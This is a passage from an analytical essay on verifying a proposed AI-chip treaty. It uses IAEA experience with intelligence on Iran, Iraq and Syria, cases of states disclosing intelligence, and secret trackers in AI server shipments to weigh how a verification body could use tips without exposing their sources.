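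If the claim passes these checks, the agency always starts by raising it with the state concerned. It says this settles most cases. If it doesn't, the agency can ask for access, either under the Additional Protocol or through a special inspection like the one it requested in North Korea. If inspectors conclude that the state has broken its agreement, the director general must inform the board, which calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the breach to the Security Council.

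These steps can take years. The agency learned of the main Iranian documents in 2005 and was still going through them with Iran in 2008. The draft treaty on AI chips would give a suspected state five days to explain itself.

### The coherent picture

Jacques Baute, who led the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, says in the PNNL oral history that the key to judging a tip is the "coherent picture". This means everything the agency already knows about a country's programme and how the parts fit together. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they knew in detail what its programme had looked like in 1998. If a defector described a laboratory, they could quickly tell whether he was telling them something new or repeating facts that had been true fifteen years earlier.

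Old facts can make a false report look reliable. An informant who claims that a closed programme has restarted may correctly name its scientists and buildings. An analyst without the older records might count those details in his favour, although they show only that he once knew somebody in the programme or read about it.

A claim that contradicts the agency's picture may still be right. Baute thinks such a claim is always worth pursuing, with more questions and open-source research, before the agency does anything politically risky. Otherwise, having a good picture would give the agency a reason to ignore surprising information.

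Baute, who exposed the forged Niger documents before the Iraq war, also wants analysts to consider at least two explanations for every piece of evidence. One is that the information is good, and the other is that it contains a flaw, in which case the analyst must work out what the flaw might be. He blames analysts who shape their work to please their superiors for letting bad evidence through.

The same rule applies to the agency's own measurements. A wipe sample can pick up uranium from another place during collection, or from another sample in the laboratory. The agency had this problem in its early days of sampling and built a clean laboratory with money from a member state.

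In Iraq, wrong tips also did the inspectors little harm. Many of the places they visited on intelligence tips turned out to have no connection with nuclear work. Because the inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they simply recorded these sites as clean and counted this as a useful result. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, where special inspections are rare and hostile, Baute regards a visit on a poor tip as a lasting risk for the agency. The agency therefore has to rely more on vetting tips when access is harder to get.

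### A thousand pages about Iran

The agency's suspicions about Iran began in 2002 with public information, rather than secret documents, about a large underground plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Over the next two years, the agency confirmed that Iran had been using undeclared nuclear material in experiments since as early as the late 1970s.

In 2005 a member state that the IAEA has not named told the agency about more than a thousand pages of intelligence material, which became known as the "alleged studies". It included letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. If authentic, the material showed Iran working on a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of its Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload. The agency's own discoveries made it more plausible that Iran was hiding something, but could not show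 that this material was real.

Their origin remains disputed. Jenkins repeats a claim by the journalist Gareth Porter that German intelligence got them in 2004 from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. Porter's source was a former German foreign ministry official. Jenkins acknowledges there is no proof that they were fabricated, but he thinks the motive for fabricating them is easy to imagine.

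Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in the documents, but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", and concentrated on defects in their form and format. Neither the confirmation nor the denial is strong evidence of whether the documents were authentic, because a competent forger would use real names and a government with a secret weapons programme would also call the evidence forged.

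The annex to the 2011 report set out the whole case. By then more than ten member states had supplied information, including records of purchases, travel and payments, and documents on making explosive components. The agency judged the information "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources and was consistent on technical details, people and dates.

The number of states that supplied information is weaker evidence than it appears, because the annex does not say which state supplied what, and some states may have repeated information from others. The variety of the material is better evidence, since a forged drawing of a warhead would not create a payment record in another country. But much of the equipment also had civilian uses, so the purchase records are stronger evidence that Iran was buying it than that the warhead drawings were genuine.

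The agency had also done its own research. It interviewed a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran with enrichment technology. It also traced a foreign explosives expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. It established through three separate routes, including a meeting with the expert, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran later confirmed that he had been there, but said he was helping to make tiny diamonds, which explosions can produce.

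### What the agency could confirm by 2015

Iran answered more questions in 2015, as part of the diplomacy that led to its nuclear deal with six world powers. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers twelve subjects. The table shows the IAEA's findings on some of the claims.

| What member states had reported | What the agency found for itself | Its judgement in 2015 |
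|---|---|---|
| Workshops made model parts for the missile study | Visited two and saw a video of the outside of a third | The workshops matched the documents, but nothing new about the missile work |
| Iran installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin in 2000 | Satellite images of a large cylinder there in 2000, but no chamber in 2015 | The evidence did not support Iran's account of the building |
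| The weapons project had kilograms of uranium metal | Rechecked a discrepancy in a Tehran laboratory's accounts | Any such amount was within the margin of measurement error |
| Iran tested a shock-driven neutron source | Saw neutron research at one Iranian institution | One of the indicators was weaker than previously thought |

The workshop visits show that a successful check may prove little. They established that whoever wrote the documents knew about real workshops and what they could make. Genuine documents would almost certainly pass this test, but if a forger with contacts in Iran would pass it half the time, the visits only double the odds that the documents are genuine.

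In February 2012, the agency asked for access to a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing its walls and part of its roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them. When the director general, Yukiya Amano, visited the building in September 2015, he saw signs of recent refurbishment and no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there. The agency's samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients for them, which counted against that explanation. But they contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

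The agency also had to correct the location of a large explosives experiment. In 2011 it wrote that the experiment took place "in the region of Marivan", a town near the Iraqi border. By 2015 it had decided that the experiment took place at a location called "Marivan" instead. According to Iran's later comments, the test bunker was at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town. An inspector sent to the Marivan region would have found nothing, even if the experiment was real.

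Amano concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009, or of nuclear material being diverted to such work. Its board closed the matter in December 2015.

### The archive and the uranium particles

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israel announced the operation in April and shared material with the IAEA. In September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, where he said Iran was storing nuclear equipment.

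The agency did not treat the archive as proof. IAEA (2025) recounts that in 2019, after its own evaluation, the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material and sent detailed information to explain its questions. Inspectors then visited Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020, and found particles of man-made uranium at all three sites. Iran had cleared the buildings at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, in 2003 and 2004.

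In North Korea, the agency's own samples had made it more willing to believe the satellite images. In Iran, the intelligence came first, and inspectors used it to decide where to take samples. Documents that lead to uranium at undeclared places are much more credible than documents that merely mention real workshops, since few places in a country have any man-made uranium.

Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) attributes the uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. This is not absurd, since a state whose agents could carry an archive out of Tehran could also have left the particles behind, and sampling can't show who put them there. If the state that supplied the tip also planted the particles, the sample would not be independent evidence for the tip.

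But Iran's own reply shows that the agency had matched particles from Turquzabad with ones from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had experimented with uranium metal. A saboteur would have needed uranium from that laboratory or a close imitation. The sabotage theory also has to account for the agency's satellite images of containers at Turquzabad and Varamin. Iran says the images show ordinary activity at a scrap yard and that one was of poor quality. By June 2025 Iran had promised further documents about the saboteurs.

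In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment, and the agency produced *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) in response. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes its main conclusion, that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency assessed that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and "Marivan" were part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also assessed that from 2009 to 2018 Turquzabad held material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme.

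This went well beyond the judgement of 2015, when the agency had found no sign of a secret fuel cycle apart from activities that Iran had since declared. In 2011 inspectors at the Tehran laboratory had measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium than the 270.7 that the operator declared, and in 2014 the agency attributed the discrepancy to measurement error. According to the *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the agency now directly connected missing nuclear material with the four sites. A coherent picture can mislead as well as help, because an odd measurement is easy to dismiss when nothing else seems wrong.

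On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It had also based its finding against North Korea on a failure to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote on Iran.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Iran complains that it never had a fair chance to answer. It says the agency gave it no supporting documents for several claims in the 2025 assessment and raised some of those claims there for the first time, including one about a uranium metal disc at Lavisan-Shian. The agency says it provided detailed information with its earlier questions in 2019, but Iran denies receiving it. Jenkins similarly complains that Iran never saw the older documents in full.

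Rauf and Kelley trace the problem to the lack of an established process for showing intelligence to the accused state or the board. They recommend a procedure like those of the bodies for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, in which the accusing state presents its evidence to an executive council and the accused state can reply before the council decides about an inspection. Russia asked for something similar in 2014.

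Amano answered, in a quote given by Crisis Group, that the agency "does not take any information at face value". It reviews everything, including information from third parties, and uses its own expertise to reach an independent assessment. The corrected address and the weakened indicator suggest that the agency kept testing its case after publishing it.

But this does not fully answer the complaint. Iranian officials would know immediately if a letter used the wrong letterhead or gave an engineer a job he never held, while an expert in Vienna might never notice. But showing them the letter is risky, because a guilty state would learn what to clean up and might find the source more easily. At Parchin, the building work followed nothing more than a request for access. An agency that shows the accused state only part of the evidence loses some chances to catch a forgery, and its own experts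 have to make up for that.

### A picture that is going out of date

By late 2026 the agency's information about Iran was worse than at any time since the dispute began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites and had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States was threatening further attacks.

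The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, but four Western governments said the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran was also still required to give the agency a report on the damaged facilities and the material in them (IAEA, 2026).

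On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Intelligence is now more important to the agency and harder for it to judge. Suppose a government reported that Iran had moved 50 kilograms of this uranium to a tunnel. In May 2025, inspectors could have counted the containers and checked whether 50 kilograms were missing. In late 2026, they could compare the report only with a figure from before the war. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which might attract well-placed informants but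 also people who would make up information.

### What a chip verification body would lack

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in 1974, so the IAEA had 28 years of accounts and inspections to draw on when Natanz became public. By contrast, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a chip verification body would receive its first declarations 120 days after the treaty began and might receive its first tip in the same week.

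If a government reported that a company kept 8,000 undeclared chips in a hall outside the capital, the verification body could compare the report with sales records, electricity contracts and satellite images. It could also match one country's exports with another's declared holdings, much as the IAEA does with uranium. But it would not know whether the company had run a declared cluster in that hall two years earlier, in which case the informant might be out of date. It also would not know whether the company's records were usually accurate, or whether the government's earlier tips had been right.

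A body checking chip declarations could not make up for this by taking samples either, because chips do not leave residue as uranium work does. At Varamin, IAEA inspectors found uranium in wipe samples some seventeen years after the secret work there had ended.

With the draft treaty's updates every 90 days, the body would have about twenty registers from each state after five years, along with its inspection results, and could check a new tip against them. When it judged the baseline, however, its main record of what a state held would be the same declaration that the tip had called into question.

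## How disclosure can destroy a source

A verification body can test only the intelligence that governments give it, and governments often keep what they know to themselves. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that a government that has caught a rival cheating usually wants others to know, but may stay silent because telling them could show the rival how it found out. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but kept quiet.

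### When disclosure is worth its cost

In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the incrimination benefit is what a state gains by exposing a violation. Other states may press the violator to comply, and governments that were thinking of cheating may decide against it. The adaptation cost is the harm the state suffers when others learn from the disclosure and change their behaviour. If the state publishes an intercepted phone call, the target will stop using that line. If it repeats what an informant said, the target may imprison or kill the informant. States that nobody has accused can also learn from the disclosure and hide their own sites better.

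The state should disclose what it knows if the benefit is greater than the cost:

B > A

Disclosing intelligence about a violation can have an incrimination benefit, from exposing the violator, and an adaptation cost, from helping the target evade the collection method. A state faces a disclosure dilemma only when both are real. If the violator is an ally, or the state would welcome the agreement's failure, there is no incrimination benefit and the state stays silent. If the target already knows about the method, will soon find out anyway, or lacks the resources to respond, the adaptation cost is close to zero and the state can publish.

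A can be measured in years of lost reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has an informant at a hidden cluster and would need four years to replace him. If a detailed accusation has a 90% chance of exposing him, the expected loss is 3.6 years of reports. If he was going to leave the job in six months anyway, the expected loss is only about five months, so a government should be more willing to use a source that will soon stop reporting anyway. This calculation leaves out the danger to the informant.

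A government can lower the chance of exposing its informant by publishing its conclusion without the details, but this also lowers the chance of a successful inspection. Carnegie and Carson point out that the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so other states distrust a claim they cannot check. Suppose the government values a successful inspection as highly as five years of the informant's reports. If publishing full details gives a 60% chance of such an inspection, it is worth three years of reports, which is less than the 3.6 years the government would expect to lose. A bare conclusion might give only a 10% chance, worth half a year. But if it has only a 5% chance of exposing the informant, the expected loss is 0.2 years, and the government does better to publish the conclusion than to say nothing. That may be why the American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell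 chips would not say how the government knew.

Sharing the details only with close allies can leave out other countries whose support is needed. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that would trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board. Their preferred solution is an international body that can keep secrets.

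Disclosure can also destroy the evidence while leaving the source intact. Germany once released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. According to an account that Carnegie and Carson quote, this alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the graves and scatter the remains. Germany could still fly its drones, but they had less to photograph. The owner of a hidden cluster could likewise remove the chips after a disclosure.

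### Cuba, 1962 and 1963

In October 1962 the United States showed the world aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The photographs were very useful as incriminating evidence because they proved that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas.

The government was more careful with intercepted communications than with photographs. A memo in CIA's *The Aftermath*, a collection of documents from the crisis, summarises what John McCone, the agency's director, told the president's advisers. On 23 October they left the release of photographs to his discretion, and he sent two specialists to New York to help the American ambassador to the UN. On 29 October he warned that the government must prevent press stories based on "special intelligence", a term for intercepted communications. The memo doesn't explain the difference, but the obvious reason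 is that the Soviet Union already knew U-2 spy planes took photographs, having shot one down in 1960, and may not have known which of its messages the Americans could read.

The government gave away more the following February. Members of Congress were accusing it of hiding the truth about Cuba, so Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, held a televised briefing to show that the missiles were gone. Coleman reproduces the transcript in *Robert McNamara's Special Briefing on Cuba*. John Hughes of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the audience that analysts could measure objects on the ground to tenths of a foot. He explained that they had identified the missile by comparing it with one in a Moscow parade, and that one ship had sat high in the water, as if it carried something bulky but light. Each detail showed Soviet planners something about how American analysts worked.

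In two memos from March 1963, which Carnegie and Carson quote, CIA officials judged that the disclosures had done damage. In one, the office that wrote the agency's forecasts said that US intelligence had been "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid. In the other, the director passed on a damage assessment and called it an "obvious conclusion" that the disclosures had impaired the country's ability to collect intelligence.

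These memos are good evidence of what the CIA believed, but weaker evidence of what the Soviets did. The agency had an interest in secrecy, the first memo is a prediction, and neither quoted passage includes an example of anything the United States later missed. Hughes did describe Soviet crews adapting during the crisis by smearing mud or paint on the tarpaulins over their missiles, stringing up nets and bringing in anti-aircraft guns. But he presented this as a response to low-level American flights, which began the day after President Kennedy announced the discovery. Jets passing overhead at less than 1,000 feet would have alerted the crews even without the announcement.

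### India, 1995 to 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Thar Desert. Thirteen declassified American documents published by Burr (2013) show that analysts struggled to interpret the images, described in one message as "clear as mud", and puzzled for days over cables that kept changing position.

On 10 December the State Department told its embassy to raise the matter. The ambassador, Frank Wisner, met the Indian prime minister's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". According to Clark (2021), the Indians had demanded to know why the United States expected a test, and the imagery showed them the movement of vehicles and test equipment. The State Department wanted to keep this private, but the *New York Times* reported the suspected preparations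 on 15 December.

India did not test that winter. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, notes that many observers credited the American protest. Burr's documents give some reason to doubt this. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it would be typical of the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, to let his scientists prepare a test without authorising them to carry it out. If he never meant to test, the United States gained little by showing the photograph.

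India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, under a new government, and took American intelligence by surprise. Clark writes that India had learned a valuable lesson from the 1995 imagery. Burr agrees that India concealed its preparations far better the second time, but mentions that it had also learned from other earlier episodes. Best says only that the protest "may have" given India an insight into what American collection could do. All of Burr's documents are American, so they cannot show what Indian engineers concluded from the photograph. The engineers plausibly learned a good deal from it. They must already have assumed that the United States was watching the site, as the newspaper reported, but the photograph showed them what it could see there.

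Better concealment also explains only part of the surprise. Diamond (1998) reports in *India able to evade satellites* that the first clear signs of a test appeared in satellite images late on the Sunday night before it, when no analyst responsible for India was on alert. An official review found that the United States was collecting far more images than its analysts could read. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) added that the analysts should have expected both a test and an attempt to hide it, since India's new governing party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. So the 1995 disclosure probably made Pokhran harder to watch, but the United States might still have seen the test coming if it had watched more closely.

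### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building near Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Both governments believed the building was a nuclear reactor under construction, and neither told the IAEA. Israel bombed it on 6 September. The United States made its evidence public only in April 2008, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, protested that the agency should have received the information in time to check it.

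By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli missiles. The agency concluded only in May 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. A visit in the summer of 2007 might have settled the question in a day, although Syria might well have refused it.

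The two governments kept quiet, as the theory predicts, but it is not clear that they did so to protect a source. American officials said in 2008 that they had stayed silent after the raid because publicity might push Syria to retaliate. Before the raid, an accusation would have given Syria time to defend the building, and Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise. The danger to whoever had supplied the photographs may also have mattered, but the public explanation did not depend on it. When the Americans released their evidence, it included photographs of the inside of the building. Syria could then begin to look for the leak, but the reactor had already been destroyed, so the source could no longer report on it.

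### Trackers in server shipments

Smugglers of AI chips have already adapted to at least one American method. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (13 August 2025) reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers would divert to China. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities did this only with selected shipments under investigation. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers.

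Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025) notes that American law enforcement had used such trackers for decades. Reuters found a court decision about a tracker that customs officers had put in a crate of an aircraft company's equipment in 1985.

Some smugglers also knew about the trackers in AI servers before the article appeared. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted shipments for trackers, and another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro servers. Earlier that month, the U.S. Department of Justice had charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. An affidavit in the case quotes a message in which a co-conspirator told one of them, Yang Shiwei, to "pay attention to see if there is a tracker on" servers with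 Nvidia's H200 chips.

The article probably harmed the authorities less than it seems, because the most experienced smugglers were already checking for trackers. It may have warned less experienced ones. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers, so outsiders cannot tell how much information the authorities lost.

If a government publicly named the warehouse where a tracked shipment had stopped, the smugglers would probably suspect a tracker, though they might blame a driver instead. The authorities could put another device in the next suitable shipment, perhaps within weeks. But if smugglers started searching every box, all later trackers would be less useful, and that harm would last longer. Reuters' source said that a warrant makes it easier to use a tracker's information as evidence, but evidence in a criminal trial usually becomes public, so prosecutors can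 hardly avoid this harm in the end.

Publicity about secret trackers could also make an agreement on chips harder to reach. Such an agreement might need devices that report where a chip is, and a government that has read about hidden trackers has more reason to refuse them. Members of Congress and the White House had proposed requiring American companies to build location verification into their chips. A month before the article, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied.

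### What other chip sources could lose

Suppose a government announces that a company keeps 8,000 undeclared chips in a particular hall. The fewer people who could have known this, the more the company learns about the source. If 300 people knew that the hall contained chips but only four knew the exact number, publishing the number shortens the list of suspects from 300 to four. The government could say "several thousand" instead, but it would lose some credibility.

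A source inside a smuggling ring is often one of the few people who know both the number of chips and their address, so an accurate accusation puts him in great danger. The others could cut him off or harm him, and then change their brokers and routes. Intelligence services do not publish how long they take to replace such a source, but it could easily be years, because they have to find someone with the same access, recruit that person and learn how far to trust the reports. An arrest can sometimes produce a substitute sooner, as Willy Sun's may have done in the Supermicro case, but a broker who has been caught knows only what happened before his arrest.

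An accusation can reveal that a channel has been intercepted if it repeats a detail that appeared nowhere else, such as a phrase or a delivery date from a single message. The people who exchanged that message will know that someone else has read it, and they can move to another channel the same day. The intelligence service might be able to read their messages again within days if it has access to one of their phones, but it might need years if it relied on a weakness in the old channel.

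The group could also keep using the channel to send false messages, for instance about an empty hall. This may be worse for the service than silence, because the service would go on trusting the source and might pass the false report to the verification body. An informant whom the group has discovered but left in place could do the same damage.

An intelligence service with access to a cluster's computer network could see the equipment records and perhaps what the chips are doing. If an accusation quoted those records, the operator would know that somebody had copied them, and could search for the intruder, rebuild the system or disconnect it from the outside world. Getting back in might take months, and if the system had been disconnected, the service might first have to recruit someone who works there. If the service got in through a flaw in widely used software, and the operator found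 and reported the flaw, the service could also lose its access to other clusters and to targets that have nothing to do with chips.

Disclosing a satellite image usually gives away much less, since every government knows that satellites photograph its territory. The satellite will pass over again, often within days, so the service has nothing to replace. An exception is an image that reveals an unexpected ability, as the photograph of Pokhran may have done. Disclosure mainly endangers the evidence, because the owner can cover the cooling equipment or move the chips.

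Governments can disclose images with the least damage to their sources, but images are of little help in detecting clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An accusation about a smaller site would usually have to rest on a person, an intercepted message or a network, which are the sources that governments are most reluctant to expose.

### Costs that build up over time

A disclosure can also hurt sources that had nothing to do with it. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, an INSS paper on Israel's growing public use of its intelligence, Ofek Riemer warns that repeated disclosures damage a service's reputation and make it harder to recruit. An engineer is less likely to inform for a foreign government after reading that its last informant went to prison.

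Riemer also notes that when a government that often discloses what it knows says nothing, its opponent may conclude that it has a blind spot. Suppose the United States published evidence about every undeclared cluster it found. A company that had hidden two clusters and read about only one could reasonably infer that the other was still secret, and move more chips there.

But having to adapt harms the target too. When Israel revealed where the Lebanese group Hezbollah was trying to make precision missiles, Hezbollah had to move the work, which delayed it. Riemer adds that people who share a secret may stop trusting one another once they learn that it has leaked. A company that moved 8,000 chips out of a hall would have to stop whatever they were computing and find another building with enough power and cooling. That could take months, and the accuser would gain from the delay even if inspectors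 found the hall empty. But the chips would still be missing from the declaration, and the accuser might have to look for them again without the source that first found them.

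## Using intelligence without exposing its source

A government that wants inspectors to visit a hidden hall can avoid publicly revealing how it learned about the chips there. It can share its intelligence only with the verification body, leave out details that point to the source, or help the body find evidence that anyone may see. Each option gives the source some protection but makes the accusation harder to prove or slower to act on.

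### Telling only the verification body

Carnegie and Carson compare an international body that can keep secrets to a bank vault. A government gives the full report, including details about the source, to a few vetted officials. They keep it secret, check it against the body's other information, and publish only their conclusion. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that intelligence services and international bodies need each other because the services are better at finding the first sign of cheating, while an international body has the legitimacy to inspect.

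A system for protecting intelligence can be useful even if it isn't fully secure. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The organisation still kept secrets from nearly everyone else.

The earlier example of the informant whom a service would need four years to replace shows why this can be enough. Publishing full details had a 90% chance of exposing him, and the expected loss outweighed the benefit. Suppose that telling the body in confidence gives a 50% chance of an inspection, and that this chance is worth two and a half years of his reports. If the chance of exposing him is 30%, the expected loss is 30% of four years, or 1.2 years of reports. The government should then share the report, and the same holds for any chance of exposure below about 63%.

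This is less reassuring for chips than for most secrets, because the United States and China, whose declarations would matter most, are also among the countries most capable of breaking into the body's computers. If only one government got in, it could be the one under suspicion.

### What happened at the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested their theory on the IAEA, which began accepting and protecting intelligence from its members in the early 1990s. They compiled new data on the intelligence governments gave the agency and analysed all nuclear proliferation cases. After the agency strengthened its protection of this intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

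The study compares earlier and later years at one agency, so anything else that changed in the same period could explain part of the result. In that period the Soviet Union collapsed, South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. None of this happened because the IAEA had improved its protection of intelligence. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible, and their book discusses it as an alternative explanation for the results. With a single agency that reformed in a single period, it is hard to separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of the end of the Cold War.

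Evidence from other organisations helps somewhat. According to Carnegie and Carson, companies' secrets reached the World Trade Organization more often after it improved its protection of them, and the Cold War does not explain this well. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is closer to the case of chips because it needed intelligence. The United States helped set up and fund the tribunal but at first withheld what it knew about who had ordered the atrocities. Carnegie and Carson recount that the tribunal then held more witness hearings behind closed doors and adopted other safeguards. American officials began to share more, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

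The documents that Carnegie and Carson published with their data come from the IAEA and from collections such as the CIA's reading room and the US National Archives, so they probably show American sharing better than anyone else's. The data cannot include reports that have stayed secret, as reports should under a good system. A fall in the number of suspected facilities could also mean that states had learned to hide them better.

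The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that protection encourages sharing, and weaker evidence that it reduces cheating. It also does not show what kind of protection a chip agreement needs. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for sensitive information, but the reviewer in Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021) wanted to know how these procedures differ, what they cost and which work best.

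### The draft treaty's confidential channel

The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) urged the United States to seek a full intelligence office inside the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar office for chips, but one without spies of its own. Their draft treaty has an Information Consolidation division, one of seven in the verification body. National intelligence services would send their reports to this division, which would compare them with the declarations. The council that governs the agreement could act on the division's analysis by asking a state for more information or proposing a challenge inspection.

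The division would have to protect state and commercial secrets and run confidential channels. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the division must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal, and that it should avoid collecting sensitive details whenever possible. They also mention the "third party rule", under which a service needs permission to pass on a secret it received from another service.

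The clause giving the United States and China everything the body receives breaks this rule because it does not exempt intelligence. An American report about a hall in China would reach Beijing. The chance of exposing the informant would return to about 90%, so the government in the example would withhold the report. If Japan had the same information, it could give it privately to Washington, and the body would never receive it. The channel would work better for a report about a third country, although China would still learn something about American sources from it.

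One possible compromise is to let a government mark a report as restricted, so that the body passes on only what its own inspectors later find. Chinese officials might refuse to join on those terms, because the body might hold accusations against China that they could not read. Iran made a similar complaint, that it never saw the evidence against it. But without some such exception, the division would probably receive very little intelligence about the two countries with the most chips.

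### Removing the details

A government that does not trust the vault can remove identifying details from its intelligence before handing it over, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Suppose the original report reads, "On 3 March an electrician counted 1,000 eight-chip servers in the north hall of a former warehouse, and the foreman told him they had come through Malaysia." The scrubbed version might read, "A company is keeping several thousand undeclared chips near the capital."

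The second version is much safer for the electrician but of little use to anyone. The body cannot compare the date with electricity records or the 8,000 chips with a gap in Malaysian sales, and it has no address to inspect.

Missing details also create doubts about motive. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute over shipbuilding in which South Korea refused to tell the European Union what its shipyards paid for their inputs, because this would put them at a disadvantage against competitors. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real business secrets or hiding proof that it had broken the rules. Similarly, a government might publish the same accusation, with the details removed, whether it was protecting a source or had none.

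Some details help inspectors more than they help people hunting for the informant. If the exact number of chips would give the informant away but the address would not, an intelligence service can share the address and leave out the number, the date and any quoted remarks. The inspectors would have less to check from their desks, but they could still visit the site. This fails when the address is itself the secret, as it may be on a military base or inside a smuggling ring. If only five people know where the chips are, a report precise enough to act on will always point to those five.

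### Using a tip to decide where to look

The body can also keep the whole tip secret and use it only to choose where to collect its own evidence. The Yugoslav tribunal used some intelligence only as a lead to other evidence. Similarly, documents from member states helped IAEA inspectors in Iran choose where to take samples. Carnegie and Carson point out that the new evidence can remove any need to share the original secret.

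For the hall with 8,000 chips, the body might buy old images from a commercial satellite company and find that a row of cooling units appeared on the roof two summers ago. It could then ask the state why a warehouse needs so much cooling. From that question, the state would learn only what it already knew, that the body looks at satellite images.

Images are more useful after a tip than in a blind search, because analysts can study one roof for a week instead of glancing at thousands. They still won't help with most small clusters, which have no visible signs to look for.

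Keeping the tip secret also means that outsiders see only part of the case. Suppose the chance of a cluster in the hall starts at 5%, and the tip and the image each have a likelihood ratio of 10. The body, which has both, puts the chance at 84%. A government that has seen only the image puts it at 34% and may vote against an inspection. The body can say that it has other reasons for concern, but it would again be asking for trust, and the suspect would learn that someone had given it information.

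The suspected country may still guess that intelligence led the body to a particular building. If, for example, 200 buildings could hold the suspected cluster, officials will wonder why the body studied that one. The body can guard against this by buying images of all 200 and asking questions about several. This is cheap with satellite images because nobody has to travel, but methods that require a visit cost much more.

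### Hiding one visit among many

If inspectors already make routine or random visits, the body can add the suspected site to the list without giving a reason. How well this hides the tip depends on how many other places they visit.

Suppose again that there are 200 possible sites, and that the operator of the hidden cluster thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has informed on it. The body always visits a site it has a tip about, and otherwise picks sites at random. The table shows how strongly the operator should suspect a tip when the inspectors arrive.

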